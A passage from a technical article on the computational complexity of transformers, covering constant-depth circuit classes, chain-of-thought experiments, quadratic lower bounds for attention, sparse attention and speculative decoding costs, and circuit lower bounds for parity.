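A third group with 60 elements, A4 × Z5, also has a ceiling of 100%, but the models reached only 25% on it because training did not find the shallow circuit. Chains that recorded only every k-th product also failed for every k above one. A depth limit cannot explain the failure at k = 2, since a table with 3,600 rows is enough to multiply two elements. Models can therefore fail without a full chain because training did not find a shallow solution that exists.

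The same doubt applies to the tests on large models. These tests described the A5 problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With a chain of thought, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B answered correctly 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without one, no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% at any length, even on the two groups with a ceiling of 100%.

On competition mathematics, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 0.52 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The losses on MATH-500 were between 0.52 and 0.60. Qwen3-32B lost 0.82 on the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on either benchmark without a chain of thought, so these losses measure how much the models rely on it and may overstate how much serial depth the problems require.

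Other changes to the chain suggest that, in these tests, the final pass mostly copied a result the chain had already reached. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, although at least a third of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly when given only the first half of its chain, which already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

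### What fits into constant depth

TC0 is a large class that includes sorting, multiplication and division. To sort n numbers, a circuit compares every pair at once and then counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list. This takes about n² comparisons but only a constant number of levels. To multiply two n-bit numbers, a circuit adds n shifted copies of one of them at once. Division requires a more ingenious method. Under standard assumptions, TC0 also includes some cryptographic functions.

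Li and colleagues prove that constant-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial width solve exactly the problems in TC0, if a different network can be used for each input length. With constant precision, they solve exactly the problems in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of any threshold circuit of depth d and an input, and computes the circuit's output. With the right weights, a transformer can therefore carry out any shallow procedure described in its prompt.

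### Attention layers as rounds of communication

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) makes a finer comparison than TC0 allows. It matches transformer layers with rounds of massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of how clusters of computers process large datasets. In this model, the input of n words is spread over many machines, each with memory for only about n^δ words, where δ is less than 1. In each round, every machine can perform any computation on its own data and then exchange messages with the others, but it cannot send or receive more than its memory holds. An algorithm is measured by the number of rounds it takes.

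Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate any procedure with R rounds. Conversely, a procedure can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. This procedure uses one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens to compare query with key, and further machines to pass the data around.

The number of transformer layers closely matches the number of communication rounds, but the sizes match only loosely. Simulating machines with n^δ words of memory takes vectors of roughly n^(4δ) dimensions, which is useful only if δ is below a quarter, and simulating a transformer takes about n² machines. Both the feed-forward layers and the machines may compute arbitrary functions, so the comparison counts how often information moves between positions and ignores the work at each position.

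Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for a transformer to follow k hops through a string, a task that seems to take k steps in sequence. In the string "baebcabebdea", the hops start at the final a. The previous a has a b after it, so the first hop leads to that b. The b before that one has a c after it, so the second hop leads to c. Every position can look up its own first hop at the same time. In the next layer, each position looks up the hop of its destination, which gives two hops, and each further layer doubles the number. The transformers they trained matched the formula, with four layers handling up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16.

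The comparison also yields lower limits on depth, though again only under a conjecture. Researchers in parallel computing believe that distinguishing one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. If they are right, a transformer of moderate width needs a number of layers proportional to log k to follow k hops, when k is a fixed power of the text length no greater than its square root.

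### Logarithmic depth and blank tokens

If the number of layers may grow logarithmically with input length, the A5 problem becomes solvable at every length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of length n. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, and tracking the cups is such a task. 32 layers therefore suffice for 64 moves, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000 because it does not round up the logarithm.) The conjecture about TC0 and NC1 therefore does not rule out an 80-layer transformer that tracks five cups through a quarter of a million moves in one pass.

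Trained models also benefited from extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on A5 sequences and recorded the longest prefix they could follow with at least 95% accuracy. That length doubled with every 4.8 additional layers. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven elements. According to the fitted lines, a model with six layers and a width of 512 follows about 23 elements. Quadrupling its depth extends this to about 310, while doubling its width extends it to about 30. The line for width was fitted to only the best training run at each of four widths, so it is weak evidence about much wider models.

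A short chain of thought adds less computational power than extra layers do. With about log n written tokens, a constant-depth transformer can still solve only problems in TC0, because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. For n = 100,000, a chain of 17 yes-or-no tokens has 131,072 possible versions.

Blank padding tokens, such as the rows of dots researchers have tried on language models, carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. They add width and work without adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 with any polynomial number of blank tokens, and also with vectors of any polynomial width. Wider vectors can still help within TC0, since Li and colleagues prove that polynomial width lets a transformer solve problems that logarithmic width does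 not.

Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can use blank tokens to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Their construction uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers and n³ blank tokens, one for every triple of points i, k and j. In each round, the token for a triple checks whether paths from i to k and from k to j are already known. If both are, there is a path from i to j of up to twice the length. For 128 points, this takes 32 layers and 2.1 million blank tokens.

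For 100,000 points the formula gives only 52 layers, but a quadrillion (10¹⁵) blank tokens. The definition of TC0 permits such growth, because polynomial size is its only cap on work. With n = 100,000, circuits of the same depth can differ enormously in size:

| Size of the circuit | Gates for n = 100,000 | Time at a trillion gates per second |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 seconds |
| n³ | 10¹⁵ | 17 minutes |
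| n⁴ | 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| n⁵ | 10²⁵ | 320,000 years |

Every row is compatible with TC0, as is any higher fixed power, so membership in TC0 doesn't usefully limit the work needed to redo a model's computation.

### What is proved without conjectures

Almost every result in this literature that places a problem outside TC0 depends on a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal list tasks that their theorem rules out, including solving linear equations exactly and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Even to rule out the second, they have to assume that TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

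Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, explain that theorists can prove little outright about how many wires a threshold circuit needs to compute a given function. For circuits of depth d with n inputs, the best known lower bounds are about n^(1+c⁻ᵈ) wires for certain functions, where c is a constant greater than 1. If c were 2, a circuit with 100,000 inputs and a depth of 10 would need about 101,000 wires, barely more than one per input. Proving a bound of n^(1+1/d), about 316,000 wires in the same case, would be a breakthrough. Simulating a single attention layer takes at least on the order of n² wires, or 10 billion, so the known bounds exclude nothing that a transformer might do.

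Chen and colleagues get around this obstacle by using a restriction that general circuits lack. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind current language models, a position cannot use anything later in the text. Their task is a series of L lookups, in which the result of each lookup, together with another part of a query, determines which entry to find in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use and puts the query at the end. The positions that hold a table are therefore processed without information about which entry will be needed.

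They prove, with no conjecture, that a decoder with L layers cannot do this whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where H is the number of heads per layer, d the length of each head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. The product H · d · p limits how much information a position can collect in one layer. The proof goes through the layers and constructs, for each one, a large set of tables that later positions cannot yet tell apart. After L layers, the final position still cannot distinguish between tables that require different answers.

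With one extra layer, L + 1 in total, a decoder can do the task using a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. So can a one-layer decoder that writes L steps of chain of thought. The lower bound holds even when the feed-forward layers compute arbitrary functions, so no amount of computation at individual positions can make up for the missing layer.

The theorem applies only to texts far longer than any real one. For Gemma 3 1B, H · d · p is 4 × 256 × 16 = 16,384. For a model with these dimensions and only two layers, the theorem's condition first holds at about 10¹⁰⁷⁹ tokens. The method also depends on information flowing one way. For encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable lower bound would imply a breakthrough on circuits.

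## The cost of computing a forward pass exactly or approximately

A circuit of small depth finishes quickly when enough processors share the work, and it can run in very little memory. Neither advantage reduces the number of operations, so anyone who wants the output for one input more cheaply than by running the network has to find operations to leave out. (Averages over many inputs are a separate problem.)

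### Trading memory for time

TC0 lies within logarithmic space, so a machine can solve any problem in TC0 with working memory proportional to log n, as long as a simple procedure can generate the circuits' wiring. The machine saves memory by recomputing values instead of storing them.

Suppose a threshold circuit has ten levels of 1,000 gates, and each gate reads all 1,000 values from the level below. A machine can evaluate one gate at the top by computing that gate's inputs one at a time. For each level, it stores only which input it has reached and how many ones it has counted. That takes two 10-bit numbers per level, or 200 bits for all ten. But the machine re-evaluates a lower gate every time a higher one reads it, so it reads the circuit's inputs 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ times. Evaluating the circuit level by level from the bottom takes only about 10 million reads, but uses 2,000 bits of memory.

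Programs that run language models can cache keys and values, which uses more memory but avoids recomputing them for each new token. In Gemma 3 1B, the cache reduces the work of adding a token to a full-length text by a factor of about 20,000.

### Why attention compares every pair

Attention combines little depth with a great deal of work, and theorists understand its cost better than that of any other part of the transformer. For a query q, an attention head computes

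output = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/d)

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of the vectors. (Real models usually divide by √d, which has the same effect as rescaling the queries and keys.) For all n queries together, this is Att(Q, K, V) = D⁻¹AV. The matrix A = exp(QKᵀ/d) holds the n² weights, and D holds the sums of its rows.

*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) counts the operations needed to compute self-attention directly. For n tokens and vectors of dimension d, computing the scores takes on the order of n²d operations, the exponentials and divisions take n² each, and averaging the values takes another n²d. At Gemma 3 1B's full context length, comparing queries with keys takes 9 serial levels and averaging the values takes 16, but together these two steps take 2.2 trillion operations in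 a single block with full attention.

It isn't obvious that so much work is necessary. At that length, one head's queries, keys, values and outputs each contain 8.4 million numbers, but the head compares 537 million pairs. Without the exponential, the head could avoid comparing pairs, because (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV) and KᵀV is a small d × d table. For this head, computing KᵀV first would take 128 times fewer operations than filling in the full n × n table. The exponential prevents this regrouping because it applies to each score separately, after the head has compared the query with the key.

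A polynomial can approximate the exponential, since exp(x) is close to 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. Each power of a dot product is a sum of products of individual entries, so the regrouping works again with longer vectors. Duman Keles and colleagues show that this approximation takes time linear in n but exponential in the order of the polynomial. For vectors of 256 numbers, a second-order polynomial has 33,153 terms, more than the 32,768 tokens in the longest text Gemma can process. The polynomial is also inaccurate for large scores. At x = 10 it gives 61, while the exponential is about 22,026.

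### How fast attention would find close pairs

The evidence that no algorithm can avoid the n² comparisons comes from a reduction, a proof that a fast algorithm for attention would also quickly solve another problem that theorists believe is hard. That problem's hardness rests on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the unproven but standard assumption that no algorithm can decide whether a logical formula can be true substantially faster than by trying all assignments.

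A formula with 40 variables, written as an AND of many ORs called clauses, can be split into two halves of 20 variables, each with 2²⁰ (about a million) settings. Each setting of a half gives a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. The formula can be true exactly when some vector from the first half and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same place. Checking all pairs takes about 2⁴⁰ comparisons, as many as there are assignments to the 40 variables. A method that always found such a pair in substantially fewer steps would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

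Duman Keles and colleagues started from the orthogonal vectors problem. Later proofs start from a related problem. Given two lists of n binary vectors, the task is to find a pair, one from each list, that differs in nearly the fewest places. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that under SETH this also takes close to n² time, even when the length of the vectors is only a constant multiple of log n.

In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) turn the search for close pairs of binary vectors into an attention problem. They first append to each vector a copy with its zeros and ones swapped, so that half the entries of the extended vector are ones. The dot product of two extended vectors is the number of places in which the original vectors agree, so closer pairs have larger dot products.

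The vectors of one list then become queries and those of the other become keys. Haverbeck and colleagues shift and scale the entries so that a pair within a chosen distance t scores at least 2 ln n, while a pair farther apart than t by some fixed percentage scores at most −ln n. After the exponential, a close key has a weight of at least n² and a far key at most 1/n.

An attention algorithm returns only averages, which could hide a single close key among many far ones. Haverbeck and colleagues therefore add n dummy keys, each with a score of 0 and so a weight of 1. Genuine keys have the value 1 and dummies have the value 0, so the output for a query is the share of its attention that goes to genuine keys. With n = 1,000, the dummies' weights total 1,000. One close key has a weight of at least a million, which makes the output at least 0.999. If all the genuine keys are far away, their combined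 weight is at most 1 and the output is at most 0.001. Even a crude approximation can distinguish these two cases. Repeating the test for each distance t gives the distance between the closest pair, and there are few distances to try because the vectors are short.

The construction also explains why the size of the entries matters. A score is a dot product divided by d, so if no entry exceeds B, no score exceeds B². A score can reach 2 ln n only if B is at least √(2 ln n), which is about 3.7 for n = 1,000. If entries grow more slowly than √log n, then in long texts no key can outweigh all the others, and the reduction fails.

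### From near-exact answers to any useful accuracy

Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds, computing softmax attention takes nearly quadratic time in the sequence length n, whether exactly or with any relative error below 100% in each output entry. Their proof uses vectors whose dimension d grows faster than log n and whose entries are very large, of order d^(3/2) according to Haverbeck and colleagues.

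Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, found a sharp threshold in the size of the entries. When d is at most of order log n and the entries grow more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention in near-linear time, n^(1+o(1)), with error at most 1/n^c for any chosen constant c. When the entries are of order √log n, SETH rules out such precision in truly subquadratic time, meaning n^(2−q) for some fixed q > 0.

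Haverbeck and colleagues point out that the known results didn't even exclude a linear-time algorithm with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰, which for 1,000 tokens is 10⁻³⁰⁰. Other researchers had studied lower temperatures, at which the scores are larger and attention concentrates on fewer tokens. They could exclude a linear-time algorithm with constant error, but only for entries that grow as a power of n.

Haverbeck and colleagues close the gap for vectors of dimension order log n with entries of order √log n. Because the values lie between 0 and 1, answering ½ everywhere is never off by more than ½. Answering 0 everywhere has a relative error of 100%. Under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than these trivial answers on all inputs.

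This holds even if the algorithm can first preprocess the keys and values for any polynomial amount of time. In the reduction, the keys and values depend on only one of the two lists, and the other list enters through the queries. So polynomial-time preprocessing of a cached text does not make it possible to answer every later query in truly sublinear time, n^(1−q).

Knowing that one token receives most of the attention doesn't make the computation easier either. Haverbeck and colleagues prove that finding a small set of keys with a constant share of the attention is just as hard, even when a single key has that share. Their proof makes several copies of the keys and shifts the scores at random, so that a single close key very probably outweighs all the others in at least one copy.

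Near-linear algorithms exist if either condition is relaxed, so that the entries grow more slowly than √log n, or the vectors' dimension grows more slowly than log n while the entries stay of order √log n. *WildCat* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026) selects a small set of keys and reweights them to represent all the others. For bounded inputs, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−√(log log n)), eventually faster than any fixed power of n. But √(log log n) grows extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.6 at a million tokens and reaches 2 only beyond 10²³ tokens.

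Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* that under SETH, a transformer with L layers of H heads needs LHn^(2−o(1)) time in the worst case, about as much as computing each head separately. Sharing work between heads therefore can't save much time in the worst case, whereas multiplying one matrix by many vectors together can take fewer operations than multiplying it by each in turn. Their proof uses the problem of finding three vectors, one from each of three lists, with no position where all three have a 1. They build the third list into the network's weights, one vector per head, so that each head has a different search.

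### What the lower bounds leave open

These lower bounds all apply to the worst case. Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast algorithms may work well on typical inputs, or have guarantees for inputs with a particular structure, and conclude that fast algorithms must exploit such structure. In a trained model, the queries and keys are computed from text using particular weights, and nobody has shown that they ever resemble the vectors in the proof.

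The theorems also allow large practical savings. At a million tokens, n² is 10¹² and n^1.9 is 2.5 × 10¹¹, so a truly subquadratic algorithm may save only a factor of four. An algorithm that takes n²/log₂ n steps would save a factor of 20 without being truly subquadratic, and no result under SETH rules it out.

*Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that the bound on entries required by Alman and Song's near-linear algorithm rarely holds in practice. The bound is also hard to apply to a particular model at current text lengths. It requires the entries to grow more slowly than √(ln n), which is 3.2 at 32,768 tokens and 3.7 at a million, but it doesn't specify how far below those values they must stay.

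### Sparse attention

Several large open-weight models now reduce the computation in attention by attending to only a few selected tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token for the current query. The main attention then uses only the k tokens with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), k is 2,048, so over a text of n tokens the main attention performs about 2,048n comparisons instead of a number proportional to n².

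The indexer still compares every pair. Each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers, but the total compute grows quadratically with the length of the text, and in long texts the indexer takes most of the time. Park and Hwu (2026), in *AttentionIndex*, timed the processing of a million-token input. Scoring and selecting took 53% of the time in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2.4 times as long as the sparse attention itself, and 58% in GLM-5.3, 5.2 times as long.

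DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of entries as well. In V4-Flash, 21 layers merge every four tokens into one entry, score all the entries and read the best 512. Another 20 layers, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), read a cache compressed 128 to 1. Leaving aside a small window of recent tokens, one new token at the end of a million-token text requires roughly the following:

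| Operation in DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Layers | Entries per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexer scores | 21 | 250,000 | 5.3 million |
| Attention to selected entries | 21 | 512 | 11,000 |
| Attention to the 128-to-1 cache | 20 | 7,800 | 156,000 |
| Full attention, for comparison | 41 | 1 million | 41 million |

About 97% of the remaining comparisons are used to choose what to read. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that at this length V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs, and that the larger V4-Pro needs 27%. Part of V4-Flash's saving comes from its being a smaller model than V3.2, and not from attention.

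These savings come from running a different network, so they don't reduce the compute needed to obtain a dense model's output. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training an earlier model further with sparse attention. According to *IndexCache*, the indexer first learns to imitate the full attention pattern while the rest of the model stays fixed, and then the whole model adapts to attending only to the selected tokens.

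Attempts to speed up the indexer come closer to simulating a given network, because they try to recover the same selection with fewer comparisons. HiSA divides the text into blocks, scores each block's average key, and searches only the highest-scoring blocks. Park and Hwu tested it on GLM-5.3 with a budget of about 8,000 candidate tokens. On LongBench-v2, a long-document benchmark, HiSA recovered 83.9% of the indexer's choices at 16,000 tokens but only 41.8% at 256,000. One important token in an otherwise irrelevant block barely changes the block's average, so HiSA tends to miss it.

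Park and Hwu group similar keys instead of neighbouring ones. At a million tokens, this is nearly as fast as HiSA and recovers 17 percentage points more of the selection on GLM-5.3 and 10 more on V4-Flash. On long-text benchmarks, accuracy is up to 18.4 points higher than with HiSA at an equal budget, so some of the tokens HiSA misses affect the model's answers.

The method processes the input 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as scoring every key. Even if selection took no time, V4-Flash would run only 2.1 times as fast and GLM-5.3 only 2.4 times as fast, because the rest of the model still has to run. The search also takes more work as the text gets longer. With about 128 keys per group, a million tokens form about 8,000 groups, and each query has to score every group before it can examine the keys in any of them.

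*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lets a layer's attention use the selection from an earlier indexer, so it can run at the same time as the layer's own indexer instead of waiting for it. This saves time but doesn't remove any comparisons.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also reduces generation time, but it usually increases total work. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model processes them all in one pass. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first mismatch with the large model's predictions, and replaces the mismatched token with the large model's. If the large model always chooses its highest-scoring token, the text is the same as it would have produced alone, apart from rounding differences. If it samples tokens at random from its probabilities, a suitable acceptance rule preserves those probabilities.

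The gain depends on how often the draft is right. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being accepted if all those before it were. One pass of the large model then yields on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens.

If a drafting step takes a twentieth as long as a pass of the large model, and checking five positions takes no longer than processing one, the system generates text about 2.8 times as fast. But the large model processes five positions for every 3.4 tokens generated, so it does about 50% more work per token, in addition to the drafting. If each drafted token has a 50% chance of being accepted, the speed-up falls to 1.6 times and the large model does about 2.6 times its normal work per token.

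Generating one token at a time uses the hardware poorly because the processor has to fetch every weight from memory for a single multiplication and addition. Checking five tokens in one pass is faster than generating them one at a time because the processor uses each fetched weight five times.

The program must also remove rejected tokens' data from the cache. In an ordinary cache, it can delete their keys and values. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-V4's cache entries combine information from several positions, so the program must keep the compressed history consistent with the tokens it accepts.

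The small model's drafts can themselves serve as predictions of the large model's output. When a draft token is correct, the small model has found it with a fraction of the large model's computation. But confirming that a draft is correct requires running the large model.

### The feed-forward layers

In Gemma 3 1B, the feed-forward layers perform about 73% of the operations in a pass over the longest permitted text. Comparing tokens and averaging their values accounts for 18%, so eliminating that work would still leave more than four fifths of the operations. Attention takes a much larger share only in much longer texts, where its work grows faster than the feed-forward work, which is proportional to the number of tokens.

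The lower bounds on attention don't apply to the computation in feed-forward layers. Saha and colleagues prove theirs for transformers without these layers, and note that in practice a feed-forward layer takes time roughly proportional to its input width times its hidden width.

When a layer processes many tokens together, fast matrix multiplication can in theory reduce the total number of operations. Saha and colleagues cite a method that multiplies an n × n matrix by n vectors in about n^2.372 operations instead of n³. Its constant factors are far too large for real hardware, and it doesn't help with a single new token because there is only one vector to multiply.

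For most settings of a transformer's weights, no exact method can process one token with far fewer operations than there are weights. There are 2^(16P) ways to set P weights of 16 bits each, and different settings mostly compute different functions. Describing one gate of a circuit takes only some tens of bits, so there are too few circuits with far fewer than P gates to cover all these functions. However, training doesn't pick settings at random, and trained weights may well have structure that would allow a method with fewer operations. For example, some models lose little accuracy when whole layers are removed. Nobody has proved how many operations an equivalent computation could save in the dense layers of any large trained model.

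A forward pass could use less computation by skipping the hidden units that contribute nothing to a particular token. In a layer that replaces negative results with zero, those are the units whose weighted sum is negative. But identifying them without computing the sums is a search problem much like finding the relevant keys in attention. A feed-forward layer in Gemma also has only six times as many hidden units as inputs, so even an approximate test of each unit must require very little computation to be worthwhile.

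Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their experts for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%. In its first few blocks, a fixed rule picks the experts based on the token's identity, so the choice takes almost no computation. As with sparse attention, the model learns its weights with the selection in place, so this method doesn't reduce the computation needed to run an existing dense network.

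## Whether a shallow circuit must have a short description

Even if no method computes a forward pass with much less work, the network may have a description far shorter than its list of weights, just as four lines of code can describe a million additions. Such a description would help explain the network, but small depth does not guarantee one, because every function has a shallow circuit if the circuit can be large enough. For some kinds of small circuit, though, low depth lets an observer work out a good approximation from examples alone, and theorists know roughly where this stops being possible.

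### Functions and weights without a short description

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns one bit. A circuit can implement its lookup table as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each input string that gives a one. For example, a circuit that tests whether at least two of three bits are ones has four ANDs, which recognise 110, 101, 011 and 111. Not counting NOT gates on the inputs, such a circuit has two levels however complicated the function is, but it may need up to 2ⁿ ANDs for n inputs.

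Most of these tables have no much shorter description. A function of ten bits has a table with 1,024 rows, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. A description is also a string of bits, and fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings are more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one in a thousand of these functions can have a description that saves more than ten bits, although every function of ten bits has a circuit of depth two.

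The same counting argument applies to a network's weights, however many layers it has. Most settings of P parameters with b bits each have no description much shorter than Pb bits. For example, a billion 16-bit parameters take up 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Fewer than one in 10²⁴⁰⁸ of their possible settings has a description that saves more than a kilobyte (8,000 bits).

Some settings compute the same function, so there are fewer functions than settings. For example, reordering the 6,912 units of a feed-forward layer in Gemma 3 1B, together with their weights, changes the output only by rounding. But over all 26 layers, leaving out the order of the units saves only about 2 million of the 16 billion bits.

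### Bits per parameter in trained models

The count leaves open whether a trained model has a short description, because training searches for the rare settings that predict text well.

The training program, its random seed and the data together describe the weights, because they determine them if the hardware always rounds the same way. For the small transformers that learned to multiply in the group A5, a short program can generate the data too, so a few pages of code would describe the weights however many there were. This description explains little, because the only obvious way to learn anything from it is to train the model again. For a large language model it isn't short either, because the training text usually takes up much more space than the weights.

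Experiments with random data give a lower limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on uniformly random data. Such data contains no pattern to generalise from, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The amount memorised grew with dataset size until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

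A description of a model filled in this way can't be much shorter than what the model has memorised. The description and a list of the model's errors would together be enough to reconstruct the random data, and almost no random data has a description noticeably shorter than itself.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled datasets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, so at least half of each 16-bit weight was unnecessary for storing the facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

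| For a model with a billion parameters | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits each | 16 billion | 2 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits each | 8 billion | 1 GB |
| Random data it can memorise, by the estimate of Morris and colleagues | 3.6 billion | 450 MB |
| Facts it can store, by the estimate in *Physics of Language Models* | 2 billion | 250 MB |

These are capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text may use them differently. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorise until they reach capacity, then begin to generalise and memorise less of any particular text. A general rule can take far fewer bits to store than the cases it covers.

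Unrelated facts allow no such saving, because nobody can derive the capital of one country from the capitals of others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this to estimate how many parameters a closed model has from the facts it knows, combining the two measurements into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a complete description of a billion-parameter model filled with facts would take at least 250 megabytes. The part of an explanation that matters to most readers could still be short if it described once how the model looks up a fact and left the facts to an appendix. The measured capacities don't show how the bits of a real language model divide between facts and procedures.

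### Parity at different depths

Reducing the depth of a circuit can make it far larger. The standard example is parity, the test for an odd number of ones. Someone reading the bits one at a time only has to remember whether the count so far is odd. A circuit can instead combine the bits in pairs, using a tree of exclusive-ors. Each exclusive-or of two bits takes three AND and OR gates, so the tree computes the parity of a million bits with about 3 million gates in 40 levels.

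A two-level circuit that computes parity as an OR of ANDs is a lookup table. If one of the ANDs did not read some input, it would accept two strings that differ only in that input. Those strings have opposite parity, so the circuit would be wrong on one of them. Every AND must therefore read all n inputs and accept only one string, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, one for each string with an odd number of ones.

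Adding a third level reduces the number of gates needed. The circuit can split the million bits into a thousand blocks of a thousand, compute the parity of each block from a table, and combine the thousand results with another table. Each table can be either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs, so one can choose forms that let the two middle levels merge, leaving three levels in total. In general, a circuit of depth k can compute the parity of n bits with about n · 2^(n^(1/(k−1))) gates.

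In 1986, Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, proved that no method does much better. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives his bound with an explicit constant: a circuit of depth k needs at least 2^(n^(1/(k−1))/10) gates. For a million bits, the two formulas give the following:

| Depth | Gates that are enough | Gates that are provably necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |
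| 3 | 10³⁰⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 10³⁶ | about 1,000 |
| 7 | 1 billion | no useful bound |
| 40 (tree) | 3 million | no useful bound |

The first row uses the exact count for two levels. The columns differ widely at this input length, but for every fixed depth both numbers grow exponentially with the same root of n.

Håstad's proof fixes most of the inputs at random and leaves the rest free. A single one makes an OR gate constant, and a single zero does the same to an AND gate, so large gates tend to disappear. Håstad's switching lemma shows that one can then almost certainly rewrite an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs. These new ORs merge with the ORs on the next level, and the circuit loses a level without growing much. Parity does not get simpler this way, because it still depends on every free bit. Repeating the step would therefore turn a small circuit for parity into one with two levels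 and small gates that still computed the parity of many bits. That is impossible, because each AND would need all of those bits as inputs. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of this proof.

Håstad also showed that, for each k, some functions have circuits of depth k whose size is proportional to the number of inputs, but require exponentially many gates at depth k − 1.

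A huge circuit can have a short description. "One AND for every string with an odd number of ones" describes the whole two-level circuit for parity. But someone who had only the gates would have to discover this rule from their pattern, whereas the rule is explicit in the clerk's procedure. A network that flattens a serial procedure into fewer layers, as some small trained transformers do, may be harder to understand than a deeper network that carries it out step by step.

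Shallow circuits need a large number of gates to compute parity only if their gates cannot count. With threshold gates, n gates can test whether the input has at least k ones, for each k from 1 to n, and one more gate can combine the results by alternately adding and subtracting them. For circuits with threshold gates, the argument that flattening requires many more gates therefore depends on a harder task, such as tracking the five cups, and on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

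### Learning AC0 circuits from examples

AC0 circuits are easier to predict because they are weak at parity. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) proved in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* that one can learn such a circuit's behaviour from random examples, without seeing its gates.

Their method writes ones as +1 and zeros as −1 and compares a function with the products of groups of its inputs. Each product depends only on whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. The Fourier weight of a group is the share of input strings on which the function agrees with the product, minus the share on which it disagrees. The original function equals the sum of all the products, each multiplied by its weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1.

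Take the majority function of three bits. It agrees with the first bit on six of the eight possible strings, so the first bit has a weight of (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and so do the other two. It agrees with the product of all three on only two strings, which gives a weight of −½. Pairs of bits have a weight of zero. Therefore

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

For the string 110, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is correct. The three single bits account for three quarters of the total squared weight. Leaving out the last term changes the sum's value but never its sign, so the simpler formula still gives the right answer. For the parity of three bits, however, the product of all three has all the weight, and a formula without it is no better than guessing.

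Small AC0 circuits resemble the majority example. For a circuit with M gates and depth d, Linial and colleagues prove that

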